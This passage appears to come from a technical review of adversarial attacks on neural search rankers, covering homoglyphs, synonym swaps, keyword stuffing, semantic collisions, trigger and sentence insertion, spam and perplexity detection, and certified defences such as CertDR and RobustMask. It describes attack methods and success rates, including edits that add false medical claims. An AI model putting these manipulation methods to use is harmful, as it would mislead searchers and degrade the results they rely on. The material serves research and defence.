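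| Attack | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B | Mistral-Small-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (characters) | 87% | 90% | 81% | 91% |
| TextFooler (synonyms) | 89% | 92% | 85% | 91% |

The table gives the share of papers whose total score rose by at least one point. Character edits did almost as well as synonyms, with average gains of 2.6 to 4.4 points after about 50 tests per paper. These results make it plausible that typos can also promote a document in a ranking. However, the attack keeps the best result it finds, and a language model's scores can vary between runs. If they varied here, some papers would have gained a point even if the typos had no effect. Raising a score by one point is also much easier than overtaking a competitor.

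Misspelling a word can also raise a page's rank without exploiting any weakness in a neural network. If many people search for "pasport renewal" and the engine doesn't correct the spelling, a page that contains "pasport" has an exact match that correctly spelled pages lack.

### Altered characters in search engines

Boucher and colleagues studied an invisible version of this trick, which works because computers store characters as numbers and different sequences of numbers can look the same on screen. Besides look-alike letters and invisible characters, they used control codes that reverse the direction of text or delete a neighbouring character. An earlier paper, *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021), had found that a single alteration of this kind could make language-processing models perform worse.

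In the scenario they describe, someone promotes an unproven drug on several websites under a name with altered characters, then posts that altered name on social media. People who copy it into a search box find mainly those websites, because no other pages contain the name in that form. People who type the name themselves get normal results.

The team copied articles from Simple English Wikipedia to their own website, with a separate copy for each type of alteration. For Google and Bing, they used 100 articles and restricted the searches to this site. They also indexed the whole encyclopedia in Elasticsearch, an open-source search engine. There were two main tests:

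- **Hiding:** whether an altered article is missing from the first page of results when someone searches for its normal title. Compared with unaltered articles, look-alike letters raised the share of missing articles by 100 percentage points on Google, 98 on Bing and 99 on Elasticsearch. Google seemed to ignore two of the three invisible characters, which raised it by only one or two points.
- **Surfacing:** whether the altered article appears when someone searches for its altered title. On Google, articles with look-alike letters appeared more often than the unaltered ones did for their normal titles, by 58 percentage points. On Bing, they appeared less often, by 27 points.

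The advantage that altered articles had on Google may be partly an artefact. The researchers suspect that Google treated the unaltered copy and two of the altered copies as duplicates and showed only one of them.

Hiding a page effectively demotes it, because people who search normally no longer find it. Surfacing brings the page up only when the query contains the same alteration. Neither test shows that altered characters can raise a page for an ordinary query, which is the aim of a word-substitution attack. The searches on Google and Bing also excluded competing pages from the rest of the web.

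The study found an effect on live engines, which the word-substitution studies did not test. Altered queries also changed which sources the Bing and Google chatbots cited, and look-alike letters and reversed text nearly always had this effect. Boucher and colleagues informed the operators of the two commercial engines before publication, so the engines may respond differently now.

### What readers tolerate

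Readers can usually recover a word from its misspelling. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) gives "tomrow" for "tomorrow" as an error that wouldn't stop anyone from understanding a query. The ability to read words with scrambled letters is popularly called typoglycemia. GPT-4 was the most resilient of the language models tested and came close to human ability, according to the review of earlier research in *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025).

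"Pasport" keeps the meaning of the passport passage, but many readers will notice the error, and a seller may lose their trust. A synonym such as "typically" carries no such risk. But readers expect some mistakes on web pages, so a single typo could pass as the author's own.

Edits are harder to notice in long documents. Lin and colleagues asked people to identify altered scientific papers and find the altered paragraphs. They concluded that human readers can miss the edits, though the study also included synonyms and changes of style.

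Look-alike letters preserve meaning best, at least for people reading on a screen. An automatic measure that compares characters will score the swap as a large change even though readers see no difference. This may explain why the team that used such letters came last in the fact-checking competition's automatic ranking.

### Spelling correction and normalisation

A search engine can try to undo character edits before the ranker processes the text. Zhuang and Zuccon compared pyspellchecker, a rule-based spelling checker, with Microsoft's Bing checker, which uses deep learning and data from search users. They tested both on MS MARCO queries with artificial typos and on 60 real misspelled queries from an old AOL search log. The MS MARCO columns give the mean reciprocal rank, and the AOL columns give the usual TREC measure, which rewards placing results with high relevance grades near the top.

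| System | MS MARCO, correct | MS MARCO, typos | AOL, corrected by people | AOL, typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT dense retriever | 0.325 | 0.136 | 0.722 | 0.283 |
| With pyspellchecker | 0.276 | 0.231 | 0.700 | 0.475 |
| With the Bing checker | 0.324 | 0.303 | 0.719 | 0.716 |
| CharacterBERT with self-teaching | 0.325 | 0.263 | 0.706 | 0.473 |

The Bing checker removed almost all of the effect of the real typos. The simpler checker helped with misspelled queries but made correct ones worse, because it "corrected" words that were already right. New terms are a common cause of such false alarms. Existing checkers often flag "agentic", now a standard word in discussions of AI, according to *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*.

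Documents provide a spelling checker with more context than queries do, but they also contain more names, product codes and foreign words that it could wrongly change. A search engine could limit the harm by using the corrected text only for ranking and showing readers the original. It could also correct each page once, when indexing it, so that searches would not become slower.

These results come from accidental typos, but an attacker could run a spell checker in advance and keep only the misspellings it misses. The best candidates would be real words, such as "last" for "fast", which a checker can catch only from context. However, these are also the most likely to change the meaning, which the attacker is trying to preserve.

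Defending against look-alike and invisible characters requires normalisation, which converts different codes for the same visible text into one standard form. Boucher and colleagues recommend that search engines delete invisible characters, apply any control codes and replace look-alike letters with common ones. A simple pattern search can find most of these alterations, and the engine could also warn users when their query contains one. Google was resistant to two of the invisible characters, which suggests it already did some of this in 2023.

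Look-alike letters are the hardest to normalise, because a Cyrillic letter that is suspicious in "passport" is correct in a Russian word. A rule that flags words with letters from two alphabets would catch a single substitution, but not a word written entirely in look-alikes. The engine needs a list of which characters resemble which to catch such a word. Once the engine has converted the look-alikes, the ranker receives the original word and the attack doesn't affect the score.

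Neither method defends against synonyms, since a synonym such as "normally" is spelled correctly and uses ordinary letters. Liu and colleagues point out that defences against character edits tend to fail against word substitution, and vice versa. This is one reason to seek guarantees that don't depend on how the attacker chose the new word.

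## Phrase-level edits, and how the three kinds compare

Researchers use "phrase-level" in two ways, and the RobustMask paper uses both. Liu and colleagues define a phrase-level edit as a combination of several character and word edits. An example would be changing "fast service" to "quick servise" in the passport passage, which has a Hamming distance of 2. In their experiments, however, the phrase-level attacks add a string of new words to the start of a passage, which shifts every later word and so exceeds a small Hamming budget.

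Other papers use the labels differently. PAT, the attack that inserts trigger words, is phrase-level in the RobustMask paper but sentence-level in the study of the multi-granular attack. In that study, Liu and colleagues use "phrase-level" only for replacing two to five neighbouring words. They knew of no phrase-level attack on rankers, so they adapted PLAT, an attack on text classifiers. PLAT uses BART, a language model that can rewrite text, to generate several versions of a phrase, then keeps the one that changes the score most. In the passport passage, "cuts the wait" might become "makes it quicker".

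### Keyword stuffing

The simplest way to add a phrase is to copy the query. Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (*EMPRA*, 2024) put one copy at the start of each target passage, a method known as Query+. They used 1,000 MS MARCO queries and the small cross-encoder MiniLM. Every passage that started at ranks 51 to 100 rose, and 86.9% reached the top ten. Of the passages that started at ranks 996 to 1,000, 47.8% reached the top ten. PRADA's synonym substitutions brought only 3.5% of the first group and none of the second into the top ten.

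Query+ needs no surrogate, no gradients and no tests on the target ranker. It can also look harmless, since "Passport renewal time" at the start of the passport passage would read like a heading and leave the passage's meaning intact. A search engine could filter for exact copies of the query, but it would also catch the many legitimate pages that have such headings.

Longer runs of query words are much easier to notice. In the multi-granular study, Liu and colleagues overwrote part of each document with query terms, and annotators judged only 6% of these documents unaltered, compared with 90% of the originals.

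### Semantic collisions

An attacker can also promote a page with text that has nothing to do with the query. Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020), in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, call a text a collision if a model treats it as similar to the query although the two are unrelated. Their basic method builds one as follows:

1. Each position in the new text starts as a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary.
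2. The ranker's gradients show how to adjust the weights to raise the score.
3. A search from left to right replaces each mixture with a real word and keeps the best-scoring combinations.
4. The method starts again from these words and stops when the score no longer rises.

Inserting these texts into irrelevant documents improved the documents' median rank from 1,000 to around 10. This is clearer evidence of a ranker error than most synonym attacks provide, because unrelated text gives a searcher no reason to prefer the page.

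The text is usually gibberish, which a language model can detect. Song and colleagues therefore add the language model's opinion to the goal:

$$\max_c \; (1-\beta)\, S(q,c) + \beta \log P(c)$$

Here *c* is the collision, *S* is its similarity to the query according to the target model, *P* is the probability that a language model gives the text, and *β* sets the balance between *S* and *P*. Language models give high probabilities to common words repeated many times, so one variant fills part of the text with words such as "to" and "of". The result passes the filter but is even harder to read. Another variant builds the text word by word from the language model's likely continuations. The team calls these collisions "natural", although one example, written for a dialogue system, includes the words "or a human or a soldier but should".

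The main limit is access. The method needs the model's parameters, and the team left black-box attacks to future work.

### Anchor triggers

Pairwise Anchor Trigger (PAT), the method in *Order-Disorder*, works without this access. It first collects ranked lists from the target and trains an imitation model on pairs of higher-ranked and lower-ranked passages. It then uses the imitation model's gradients to write a trigger for an irrelevant passage. Further constraints favour fluent triggers that fit the passage, and PAT avoids query terms.

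PAT's success depends heavily on how well the imitation model matches the target. When Bigdeli and colleagues trained a surrogate on MiniLM's results for 6,837 queries, PAT brought 30.6% of the passages from ranks 51 to 100 into the top ten. With a ranker trained on a different set of questions, the share was 2.7%. The RobustMask paper suggests that the constraints disguising the trigger also weaken it.

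### Inserted sentences

Newer attacks insert whole sentences. IDEM, which several of these studies use for comparison, has BART write 500 short sentences that connect the query with the page, then inserts the one that best balances relevance and fluency.

EMPRA instead starts from the page's own sentences. It turns each one into a vector and moves this in 25 small steps towards the vector of an anchor text, such as the query or the top-ranked passage. A second program converts the result back into words by guessing a sentence, comparing its vector with the desired one and correcting the guess. EMPRA then tries every new sentence at every position in the passage and keeps the version with the highest value of

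$$\alpha \cdot \text{coherence} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{relevance}$$

with *α* = 0.5. BERT estimates coherence by judging whether neighbouring pieces of text belong together. A ranker other than the target estimates relevance.

With the good surrogate, EMPRA brought 95.6% of the passages from ranks 51 to 100 into the top ten, and 64.9% of those from ranks 996 to 1,000. Bigdeli and colleagues call the method surrogate-agnostic because any ranker can estimate relevance, but its success still depends on which ranker is used. With four rankers that had not learned from the target's results, the success rate for passages from ranks 51 to 100 fell to between 74.3% and 85.2%. The lowest rate came from the ranker that was best of the four at ordinary search, so search quality is a poor guide to how well a model can stand in for the target.

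These sentences can change what a page tells its readers. One example in the paper is a passage that ranked 91st for "Can anyone take prenatal vitamins?" The original passage advises readers to tell their doctor about any supplements and explains that pregnant women need more of certain nutrients.

| Attack | Edit | New rank |
|---|---|---|
| Query+ | Puts the question at the start | 1 |
| PAT | Adds "no, if anyone could even take preca" | 1 |
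| EMPRA | Adds a claim that anyone can take a prenatal vitamin during pregnancy | 1 |
| IDEM | Adds "Children, not pregnant mothers, cannot take prenatal vitamins" | 2 |
| GPT-4 | Rewrites the whole passage | 33 |
| PRADA | Replaces six words, including "minerals" with "metallurgical" | 49 |

IDEM and EMPRA both add a claim about who can take the vitamins that the original passage doesn't make, and nobody checked whether it was true. An entailment test in both directions would reveal the addition. The edited passage still contains every sentence of the original, so it entails the original, but the original doesn't entail the edited passage.

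The new claim also makes it harder to tell whether the ranker made an error. The edited passage appears to answer the query, so a higher rank is understandable even if the answer is wrong. Bigdeli and colleagues require the core content to stay similar in their definition of the attack. Their quality measures cover fluency, readability, grammar and whether readers notice the edit, but not whether the meaning stayed the same.

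### Several sizes of edit under one budget

The vitamin example compares edits of very different sizes. EMPRA's sentence adds 21 words to a 43-word passage, while PRADA replaces only six. Two studies limited every attack to 25 words.

One is the multi-granular study. The attack trains two neural networks together. One marks the places where a word, phrase or sentence edit might help, and the other chooses among the resulting edits until the budget runs out. For an edit of *n* words that does not lower the surrogate's score, the networks receive the reward

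$$r = \frac{\text{gain in score}}{n} + 0.2\,(\text{similarity} + \text{fluency})$$

An edit that lowers the score receives −1. ChatGPT rates fluency and similarity to the original, each from 0 to 1. Because the first term is divided by *n*, a ten-word sentence must raise the score ten times as much as a single word to receive the same amount.

The other study, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attack-in-the-Chain*, has a language model edit the page over five rounds. In each round, GPT-3.5 chooses five higher-ranked documents as guides, borrows phrases from each to make a separate version of the target, and the attack keeps the version that ranks highest. The number of words to change depends on the distance to the guide:

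$$n = 25 \cdot \frac{\text{current rank} - \text{guide's rank}}{\text{original rank}}$$

If a document starts at rank 60 and the guide is at rank 12, the formula allows 20 words. If the document then reaches rank 12 and the next guide is at rank 3, the formula allows about four more. The method relies on the language model to keep to these limits.

Trying five versions in each of five rounds takes only 25 tests on the target ranker. The paper reports an average of 218.4 tests for PRADA, which also has to collect results for its surrogate.

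Both studies attacked RankLLM, a mid-sized model trained to imitate ChatGPT's rankings. The table shows their results on MS MARCO documents. The last row comes from Liu and colleagues, and the other rows come from the multi-granular study.

| Attack | Type of edit | Into the top 10 from ranks 30–60 | Into the top 10 from the last five of 100 | Judged unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword stuffing | Query terms | 79.4% | 19.7% | 6% |
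| PRADA | Synonyms | 60.9% | 6.7% | 53% |
| PLAT | Rewritten phrases | 55.8% | 5.9% | 62% |
| PAT | Trigger | 72.1% | 14.9% | 58% |
| IDEM | Sentence | 79.2% | 21.8% | 79% |
| Multi-granular | Words, phrases and sentences | 85.8% | 34.3% | 87% |
| Attack-in-the-Chain | Edits by GPT-3.5 | 87.5% | 31.6% | 85% |

Longer edits do not always work better. PLAT's rewritten phrases did slightly worse than PRADA's synonyms, while the attacks that added material about the query did best. Combining different types of edit also helped. When the multi-granular attack was limited to one type per document, 21.2% of the lowest-ranked documents reached the top ten, about the same as with IDEM alone.

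The order of the attacks is more reliable than the exact figures. PRADA scores 60.9% here but 3.5% in the EMPRA study. The EMPRA team used short passages that started at ranks 51 to 100, which explains part of the gap but perhaps not all of it.

The second study also provides little independent confirmation of the first. Its MS MARCO results for the older attacks are the same as the multi-granular paper's. Against BERT, the results it reports for these attacks on TREC 2019 are identical to the earlier paper's results on ClueWeb09, a different collection, so at least one set must be mislabeled.

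The paper also reports an average gain of 44.5 places against BERT, which is impossible if the researchers chose documents evenly from ranks 30 to 60, as they describe. Those documents would start at an average rank of about 45, so moving all of them to first place would gain about 44 places, and 5.1% of them did not reach the top ten.

In the paper's main example, the query is "treating tension headaches medication" and the target is a page about where headaches occur. PRADA moved the page from rank 98 to 18 with substitutions such as "site" for "location". GPT-3.5 moved it to rank 2, but added "strain or pressure" to the causes of headaches and stated that the condition requires specific treatments. GPT-3.5 was prompted to make the page more relevant to the query, so this promotion may not be an error either.

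PRADA's pages stayed closer to the originals than those of the other older attacks, as measured by OpenAI embeddings. But annotators were more likely to spot PRADA's edits than IDEM's.

### Attacks on undefended rankers

Liu and colleagues compared four attacks on TREC 2019 passages before testing RobustMask. The attacks targeted a BERT-based ranker and BGE, a widely used dense retriever.

| Attack | BERT, top 10 | BGE, top 10 | BERT, top 20 | BGE, top 20 |
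|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword stuffing (Query+) | 92.9% | 97.6% | 95.2% | 97.6% |
| PRADA | 78.6% | 35.7% | 85.7% | 30.9% |
| Natural collisions | 51.2% | 68.3% | 70.7% | 53.6% |
| PAT | 29.3% | 31.7% | 24.4% | 24.4% |

The paper's tables label these figures "defense success", but the text treats them as attack success. The text must be right, because the figures are mostly higher for the undefended rankers than for the defended ones. The introduction gives 57.4% for PRADA, which matches neither result for the undefended BERT ranker.

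PRADA's 78.6% is far higher than its 3.5% in the EMPRA study, probably because the task was much easier. Any document that enters the top ten is also in the top 20, so if the same documents had been attacked for both limits, the top-20 share could not be lower than the top-ten share. For PAT it is lower on both rankers, so the researchers must have attacked different documents for each limit, most likely those ranked just below it. They also describe the task as reversing the order of neighbouring documents. If this reading is right, a document at rank 11 needed to gain only one place to enter the top ten.

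The percentages correspond to 41 or 42 attacks, about one for each of the 43 TREC queries. With so few attacks, chance could move a percentage near 50% by about 15 points either way. PRADA's drop from 78.6% to 35.7% between rankers is too large to be chance, but chance could explain the rise for collisions from 51.2% to 68.3%.

The researchers don't explain why PRADA was so much weaker against BGE. One possibility is that a few synonyms hardly move a dense retriever's vector for the passage, while a copy of the query pulls it towards the query's vector. Another is that the surrogate resembled BERT more than it resembled BGE.

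### What detectors catch

The usual spam detector scores each page on how its terms could help it rank, and flags pages that score above a threshold. At 0.08, the most lenient threshold in Wu and colleagues' test, it caught 81.0% of pages with repeated query terms but only 7.1% of those altered by PRADA. The multi-granular study repeated the test with half as many changed words and also tried much lower thresholds.

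A fluency filter uses perplexity. For a text of *N* words, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 40 means the language model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 40 equally likely words. Bigdeli and colleagues measured perplexity on 32 passages and ran a classifier trained to recognise unacceptable sentences. The table combines these results with the spam test by Liu and colleagues.

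| Text | Flagged as spam at 0.08 | Flagged as spam at 0.02 | Perplexity | Flagged by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | – | – | 35.1 | 22% |
| Keyword stuffing | 40.3% | 94.5% | 45.0 | 53% |
| PRADA | 13.4% | 64.2% | 126.2 | 69% |
| PAT | 9.3% | 49.8% | 50.0 | 53% |
| IDEM | 17.2% | 72.9% | 39.3 | 28% |
| EMPRA | – | – | 35.3 | 28% |
| GPT-4 | – | – | 53.4 | 16% |

The stuffing row covers two methods. The spam test adds up to 25 query terms, while the other tests add a single copy of the query.

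With the spam threshold lowered to 0.02, the detector flags 64.2% of PRADA's pages. PRADA doesn't deliberately add query terms, so the detector would probably flag many unaltered pages too. The study gives no rate for unaltered pages, so readers can't check this.

Perplexity and the classifier are better at catching synonyms than inserted sentences. EMPRA's passages have almost the same average perplexity as the originals. The classifier flagged about nine of EMPRA's 32 passages and seven of the 32 originals, so it could hardly tell them apart. Liu and colleagues found a similar overlap in perplexity for GPT-3.5's edits and concluded that a filter would either miss many of them or reject too many legitimate pages.

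Human judgments of manipulation can be unreliable. For the same 32 passages, two annotators judged only 50% of the originals unmanipulated, compared with 42% of PRADA's passages, 59% of EMPRA's and 64% of GPT-4's. In the multi-granular study, five annotators accepted 90% of the originals. The EMPRA annotators may have been more suspicious, or short web passages may look odd out of context.

### Typos, synonyms and phrases compared

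None of these studies tested all three kinds of edit on the same pages with the same ranker and budget. The table therefore combines results from different experiments, and only large differences are meaningful. The attacks that move pages furthest in the ranking generally do so by adding new content, which a limit on changed words does little to control.

| | Typos and look-alike characters | Synonyms | Phrases and sentences |
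|---|---|---|---|
| **Words changed** | One for each altered word, however many letters change | For PRADA, 4.0% of a document or 7.8% of a passage on average | Often up to 12 added words in a passage, or a budget of 25 words in a document |
| **Effect on rank** | Little direct evidence for documents | Most pages rise, but PRADA brought only 3.5% of passages from ranks 51–100 into the top 10 | EMPRA brought up to 95.6% of the same passages into the top 10 |
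| **Effect on meaning** | Usually none, unless a typo creates another word or number | Three labellers gave PRADA's pages 1.37 out of 2 for consistency with the originals | Most of the original text often stays, but new text can add false claims |
| **What readers notice** | A spelling mistake, or nothing if the letters look identical | Odd words or grammar; annotators judged 42–85% of PRADA's texts unaltered, depending on the study | Repeated query words are obvious; annotators judged 59–87% of texts with fluent additions unaltered |
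| **What detects them** | Spelling correction and character normalisation | Perplexity and grammar checks; the spam detector caught only 7.1% at its most lenient threshold and 19.2% at its strictest | The spam detector caught 81.0% of pages with repeated query terms at its most lenient threshold and 99.4% at its strictest; perplexity catches much gibberish but few fluent sentences |

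## What can be guaranteed within a budget

A certificate is a proof that no allowed edit can succeed, whatever method the attacker uses to find it. In the CertDR paper, Wu and colleagues define such a guarantee for rankers, called certified top-K robustness. A ranker has it for a query *q* if

$$\text{Rank}(q,d') > K \quad \text{for every } d \text{ ranked below } K \text{ and every } d' \in S(d)$$

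where *S(d)* is the set of edited documents that the budget allows. A ranker can have this property for some queries and lack it for others. If it scores each page separately, the guarantee also holds when several authors edit their pages at once, since every edited page still scores below the page at rank *K*. It doesn't stop a page from climbing from rank 60 to 11, or from tenth place to first.

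### Averaging over altered copies

CertDR and RobustMask both use randomized smoothing, a technique from image classification. The system makes many randomly altered copies of a document, scores each copy with an ordinary ranker *f*, and uses the average as the document's score:

$$\bar f(q,d) = \mathbb{E}_{R}\,[f(q,R)]$$

*R* is a random copy of *d*, and the scores lie between 0 and 1. The guarantee applies to this smoothed ranker, so a search engine has to use the averaged scores to benefit from it.

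Averaging helps because an attacker's edit affects only some of the copies. If the original and edited documents produce mostly the same copies, their averages can't differ much, however strangely the ranker scores individual texts. Suppose *b* is the most that any allowed edit can raise the average score of any document below rank *K*. The top *K* are then safe if

$$\bar f(q,d_K) - \bar f(q,d_{K+1}) > b$$

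The system only needs to compare these two neighbours, because every page further down starts with a lower score than the page at rank *K* + 1. It is hard to find a value of *b* that is both correct and small enough to be useful.

### A bound from overlapping synonym lists

CertDR makes its copies by independently replacing each word with a random word from a list of its nearest synonyms. Suppose the lists for "usually" and "normally" have ten words each and share nine of them. If an attacker changes "usually" to "normally" in the passport passage, the original passage could have produced nine tenths of the random copies with the same probability, so these contribute equally to both averages. Even if the ranker gave every copy in the remaining tenth a score of 1 and every copy they replaced a score of 0, the average would rise by only 0.1.

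Call the shared part of two lists their overlap, and let *o_w* be the smallest overlap between the list for *w* and the list for any of its synonyms. Because CertDR chooses the replacements independently, the overlaps multiply:

$$\bar f(q,d') - \bar f(q,d) \;\le\; 1 - \prod_{w \text{ changed}} o_w$$

To bound the worst case, the defender multiplies together the lowest overlaps in the document, one for each word the budget allows the attacker to change. If the budget is three words and the three lowest overlaps are each 0.9, the bound is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, so the documents at ranks *K* and *K* + 1 must differ by more than 0.271 in score for the guarantee to hold.

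In the invented list of six pages, the third page scores 0.88 and the fourth 0.62, a gap of 0.26. If these were smoothed scores and every overlap were 0.9, the bound for two substitutions would be 0.19, so the top three would be safe against two, but CertDR could not certify them against three.

Wu and colleagues prove that the bound is tight, meaning some ranker would reach it exactly. A defender can therefore improve it only by using knowledge of the particular ranker's behavior.

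The bound grows quickly with the number of changes. In CertDR's worst case, the attacker may replace every word. If every word had an overlap of 0.9, the required gap would be 0.878 for the 20-word passport passage and 0.998 for a 58-word passage. To keep the bound at 0.271 for 58 words, the overlaps would have to average more than 0.994. Words without synonyms have an overlap of 1 and add nothing to the bound, which makes that average easier to reach in practice.

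Nobody can score every possible copy, so Wu and colleagues estimate the averages from 1,000 random copies and also allow for a sampling error of 0.086 at 95% confidence. In the invented list, adding this error to the bound for two substitutions gives 0.276, which is more than the gap of 0.26, so the guarantee would cover only one substitution.

### What CertDR certifies and what it costs

Wu and colleagues tested CertDR on 200 queries with BERT as the underlying ranker. The table shows the share of queries for which they could certify the top *K* against any number of substitutions from the synonym list.

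| *K* | MS MARCO documents | MS MARCO passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 14.0% |
| 4 | 10.0% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 13.0% | 15.0% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 20 | 0% | 3.0% |

The share of certified queries doesn't fall steadily, because each certificate depends on the gap at one place in the list. On passages, CertDR certified twice as many queries for the top five as for the top four. Wu and colleagues explain that the fifth passage could often move into the top four even when no lower-ranked passage could reach the top five.

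The smoothed ranker is also worse at ordinary search. On documents, the mean reciprocal rank in the top ten fell from 0.4428 to 0.3635, a loss of 18%. Wu and colleagues limited the loss by also replacing words at random in the training documents. Without this training, the score would have been 0.2259, because a text in which every word may have changed is hard to rank.

CertDR's main assumption is that the defender knows the attacker's synonym list. Wu and colleagues draw the random replacements from the same synonym sets that they allow the attacker, so the proof does not apply if an attacker uses a word outside those sets. This could easily happen, because PRADA's counter-fitted vectors, WordNet and a masked language model all produce different substitutes. A search engine's operator could sensibly use the list instead to specify which edits should leave the ranking unchanged, but an attacker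 could still avoid the guarantee by choosing other words.

Wu and colleagues also attacked the smoothed ranker with PRADA. Among the certified queries, 40.0% of document targets and 57.4% of passage targets rose in rank, compared with over 90% for the undefended ranker on all queries. These rises don't contradict the certificates, because a target can rise without entering the top *K*. But the comparison is weak, because only six of the 200 document queries (3.0%) were certified at *K* = 10, and certified queries are unusual in having large gaps.

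### A bound from hidden words

RobustMask does not need a synonym list. It makes each copy of the document by replacing most of the words with the mask token used in BERT's training, leaving *k* of the *T* words, chosen at random. The attacker may replace any *R* words with any others, but a replacement affects the score only in the copies where it is left unmasked.

The passport passage has 20 words, so there are 190 possible copies that keep only two of them. If the attacker changes "six" to "two", the changed word appears in 19 of those copies, and the other 171 are the same as before. The average score can therefore rise by at most 19/190, or 0.1.

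In general, let *H* be the set of kept positions, *s* the ordinary ranker's score, and *x_H* the copy of document *x* that shows only the words in *H*. Write *g* for the average score over all choices of *H*. For an edited document *x′*, the copies in which every changed word is hidden cancel out, which leaves

$$g(x') - g(x) = \sum_{H \text{ shows a change}} P(H)\,\big[s(x'_H) - s(x_H)\big] \;\le \sum_{H \text{ shows a change}} P(H)\,s(x'_H)$$

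The inequality holds because scores are never negative. The last sum equals the probability Δ that a copy shows at least one changed word, multiplied by the average score β of such copies:

$$g(x') - g(x) \le \beta \cdot \Delta, \qquad \Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{T-R}{k}}{\binom{T}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of copies that hide all *R* changes. For an average passage of 58 words with six kept, Δ is 0.103 for one change, 0.284 for three and 0.889 for 17. The value for three changes is close to CertDR's 0.271 because each change has about a 90% chance of being hidden, which works much like an overlap of 0.9.

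Hiding fewer words gives a much weaker bound. If each copy hides only 30% of the words and keeps 41, Δ is already 0.707 for a single change. A useful certificate therefore requires a ranker that can score a passage accurately from a few of its words.

### Two errors in RobustMask's theorem

Unlike this bound, the theorem that Liu and colleagues print for RobustMask multiplies βΔ by an extra factor of 1/C(*T*,*k*), the probability of drawing one particular set of positions. The sum over *H* already contains this probability, so the printed proof counts it twice. For 58 words with six kept, the factor is one in 40,475,358. The theorem would then certify the ranking for any gap above about 0.000000025, even against an attacker who replaced all 58 words. That can't be right, because such an attacker could copy the top-ranked passage.

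The two papers RobustMask builds on lack this factor. Levine and Feizi (2019) proved the original version for images in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, where the attacker changes pixels and the system hides most of them. They show that the probability of any label changes by at most Δ. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) adapted the method to text in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*. Their version, RanMASK, uses the bound βΔ.

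RobustMask's second error concerns β. Zeng and colleagues study classifiers, so they need to limit how many votes the correct label can lose. For that they need β only for the original text, which the defender has. A ranking attack raises a score, so here β is the average score of copies of the edited text, and the defender doesn't know what the attacker will write. Liu and colleagues nevertheless estimate β by choosing positions at random and averaging the ranker's scores for masked copies of the existing document, which doesn't contain the attacker's words.

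A simple counterexample is a ranker that gives a copy a score of 1 if it contains the word "visa" and 0 otherwise. A 58-word passage without that word scores 0, and the estimated β is also 0, so the method's bound implies that no edit can raise the score. Replacing any one word with "visa" raises it to 6/58, or 0.103, which equals the bound with β = 1, the value that Levine and Feizi in effect use. Without knowledge of the edited text, only β = 1 is safe, although Liu and colleagues present their smaller β as an improvement because it gives a tighter bound.

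Suppose all the pages in the invented list have 58 words and the scores are averages over copies with six words kept. The gap between the third and fourth pages is 0.26. If the estimate of β equals the fourth page's score of 0.62, the three versions of the theorem require these gaps:

| Words changed | Sound bound (β = 1) | Estimated β = 0.62 | Printed theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.103 | 0.064 | 0.000000002 |
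| 3 | 0.284 | 0.176 | 0.000000004 |
| 17 | 0.889 | 0.551 | 0.000000014 |
| **Most words certified with a gap of 0.26** | **2** | **4** | **58** |

RanMASK has a milder version of the second problem. Zeng and colleagues also estimate β by averaging over random positions, although an attacker would choose the positions that matter most. *MaskPure* (2024), a related defence for classifiers, uses the same approximation. A defender could in principle correct it by searching the original text for the worst positions. This wouldn't be enough for RobustMask, because the defender still wouldn't know the attacker's words.

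### What the reported certificates can support

The abstract of the RobustMask paper states that the method certifies over 20% of the candidates in the top ten against changes to up to 30% of their content. This wording is imprecise, because the paper's definition covers edits to documents ranked below the top ten, and its main measure counts queries rather than candidates. A more serious concern is that the proofs counted in the 20% figure may not be valid.

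The sound bound will probably rarely guarantee a ranking when an attacker can change 30% of an average passage, or 17 words. With 90% of the words hidden, the bound requires a gap of more than 0.889 between the tenth and eleventh passages, and neighbours in a ranked list will rarely be that far apart. The required gap is smaller for short texts. For the passport passage, 30% is six words and the gap would have to exceed 0.521.

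Liu and colleagues also describe their model as a vote on which of two documents is more relevant. Under Levine and Feizi's rule for votes, the winner's share minus Δ must stay above 0.5, so even a unanimous vote fails once Δ reaches 0.5. When each copy keeps six of 58 words, this happens at the seventh changed word, which is 12% of the passage and far short of 30%.

The experiments may not have used the theorem as printed, because the extra factor would have certified changes to 100% of the words for almost every positive gap, and the reported figures are much lower. But the procedure still relies on the estimated β and compares plain sample averages, whereas CertDR and RanMASK both allow for sampling error. The 20% is therefore best read as an estimate of how often the top ten would withstand edits of ordinary strength at random positions. A guarantee would require repeating the calculation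 with β = 1 and an allowance for sampling error.

RobustMask reports certifying 58% of queries for the top ten, against 9.5% for CertDR. For the reason given above, this doesn't show that RobustMask gives stronger guarantees. The two methods also certify different things, since CertDR's figure covers any number of substitutions from a fixed list.

Results for classifiers suggest how large a valid guarantee for text might be. Zeng and colleagues reported that RanMASK, with 90% of the words hidden, certified at least half of the news articles against substitutions of any five words, with an accuracy of 91.1%. For film reviews, the certificates covered only two words, and accuracy fell from 92.4% to 83.3%. At 90% masking, the film-review classifier failed to learn. They explain that a review's sentiment may depend on one word, such as "love", which most masked copies would hide. Relevance can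 also depend on a single word. If each copy of the passport passage kept two words, 90% of the copies would not contain "passport".

A correct certificate would be useful even if it covered only one word, because the single-word attacks by Karmakar and colleagues were successful. It would cover their substitution attack but not their more successful insertions, which fall outside a Hamming budget.

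### Attacks on the defended ranker

The theorem's errors don't affect the measured results, since a defence can work without a valid proof. Liu and colleagues repeated their four attacks on defended BERT rankers. The table gives the share of targets that entered the top ten, based on about 42 attacks of each type.

| Defence | Query stuffing | Natural collisions | PAT | PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
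| None | 92.9% | 51.2% | 29.3% | 78.6% |
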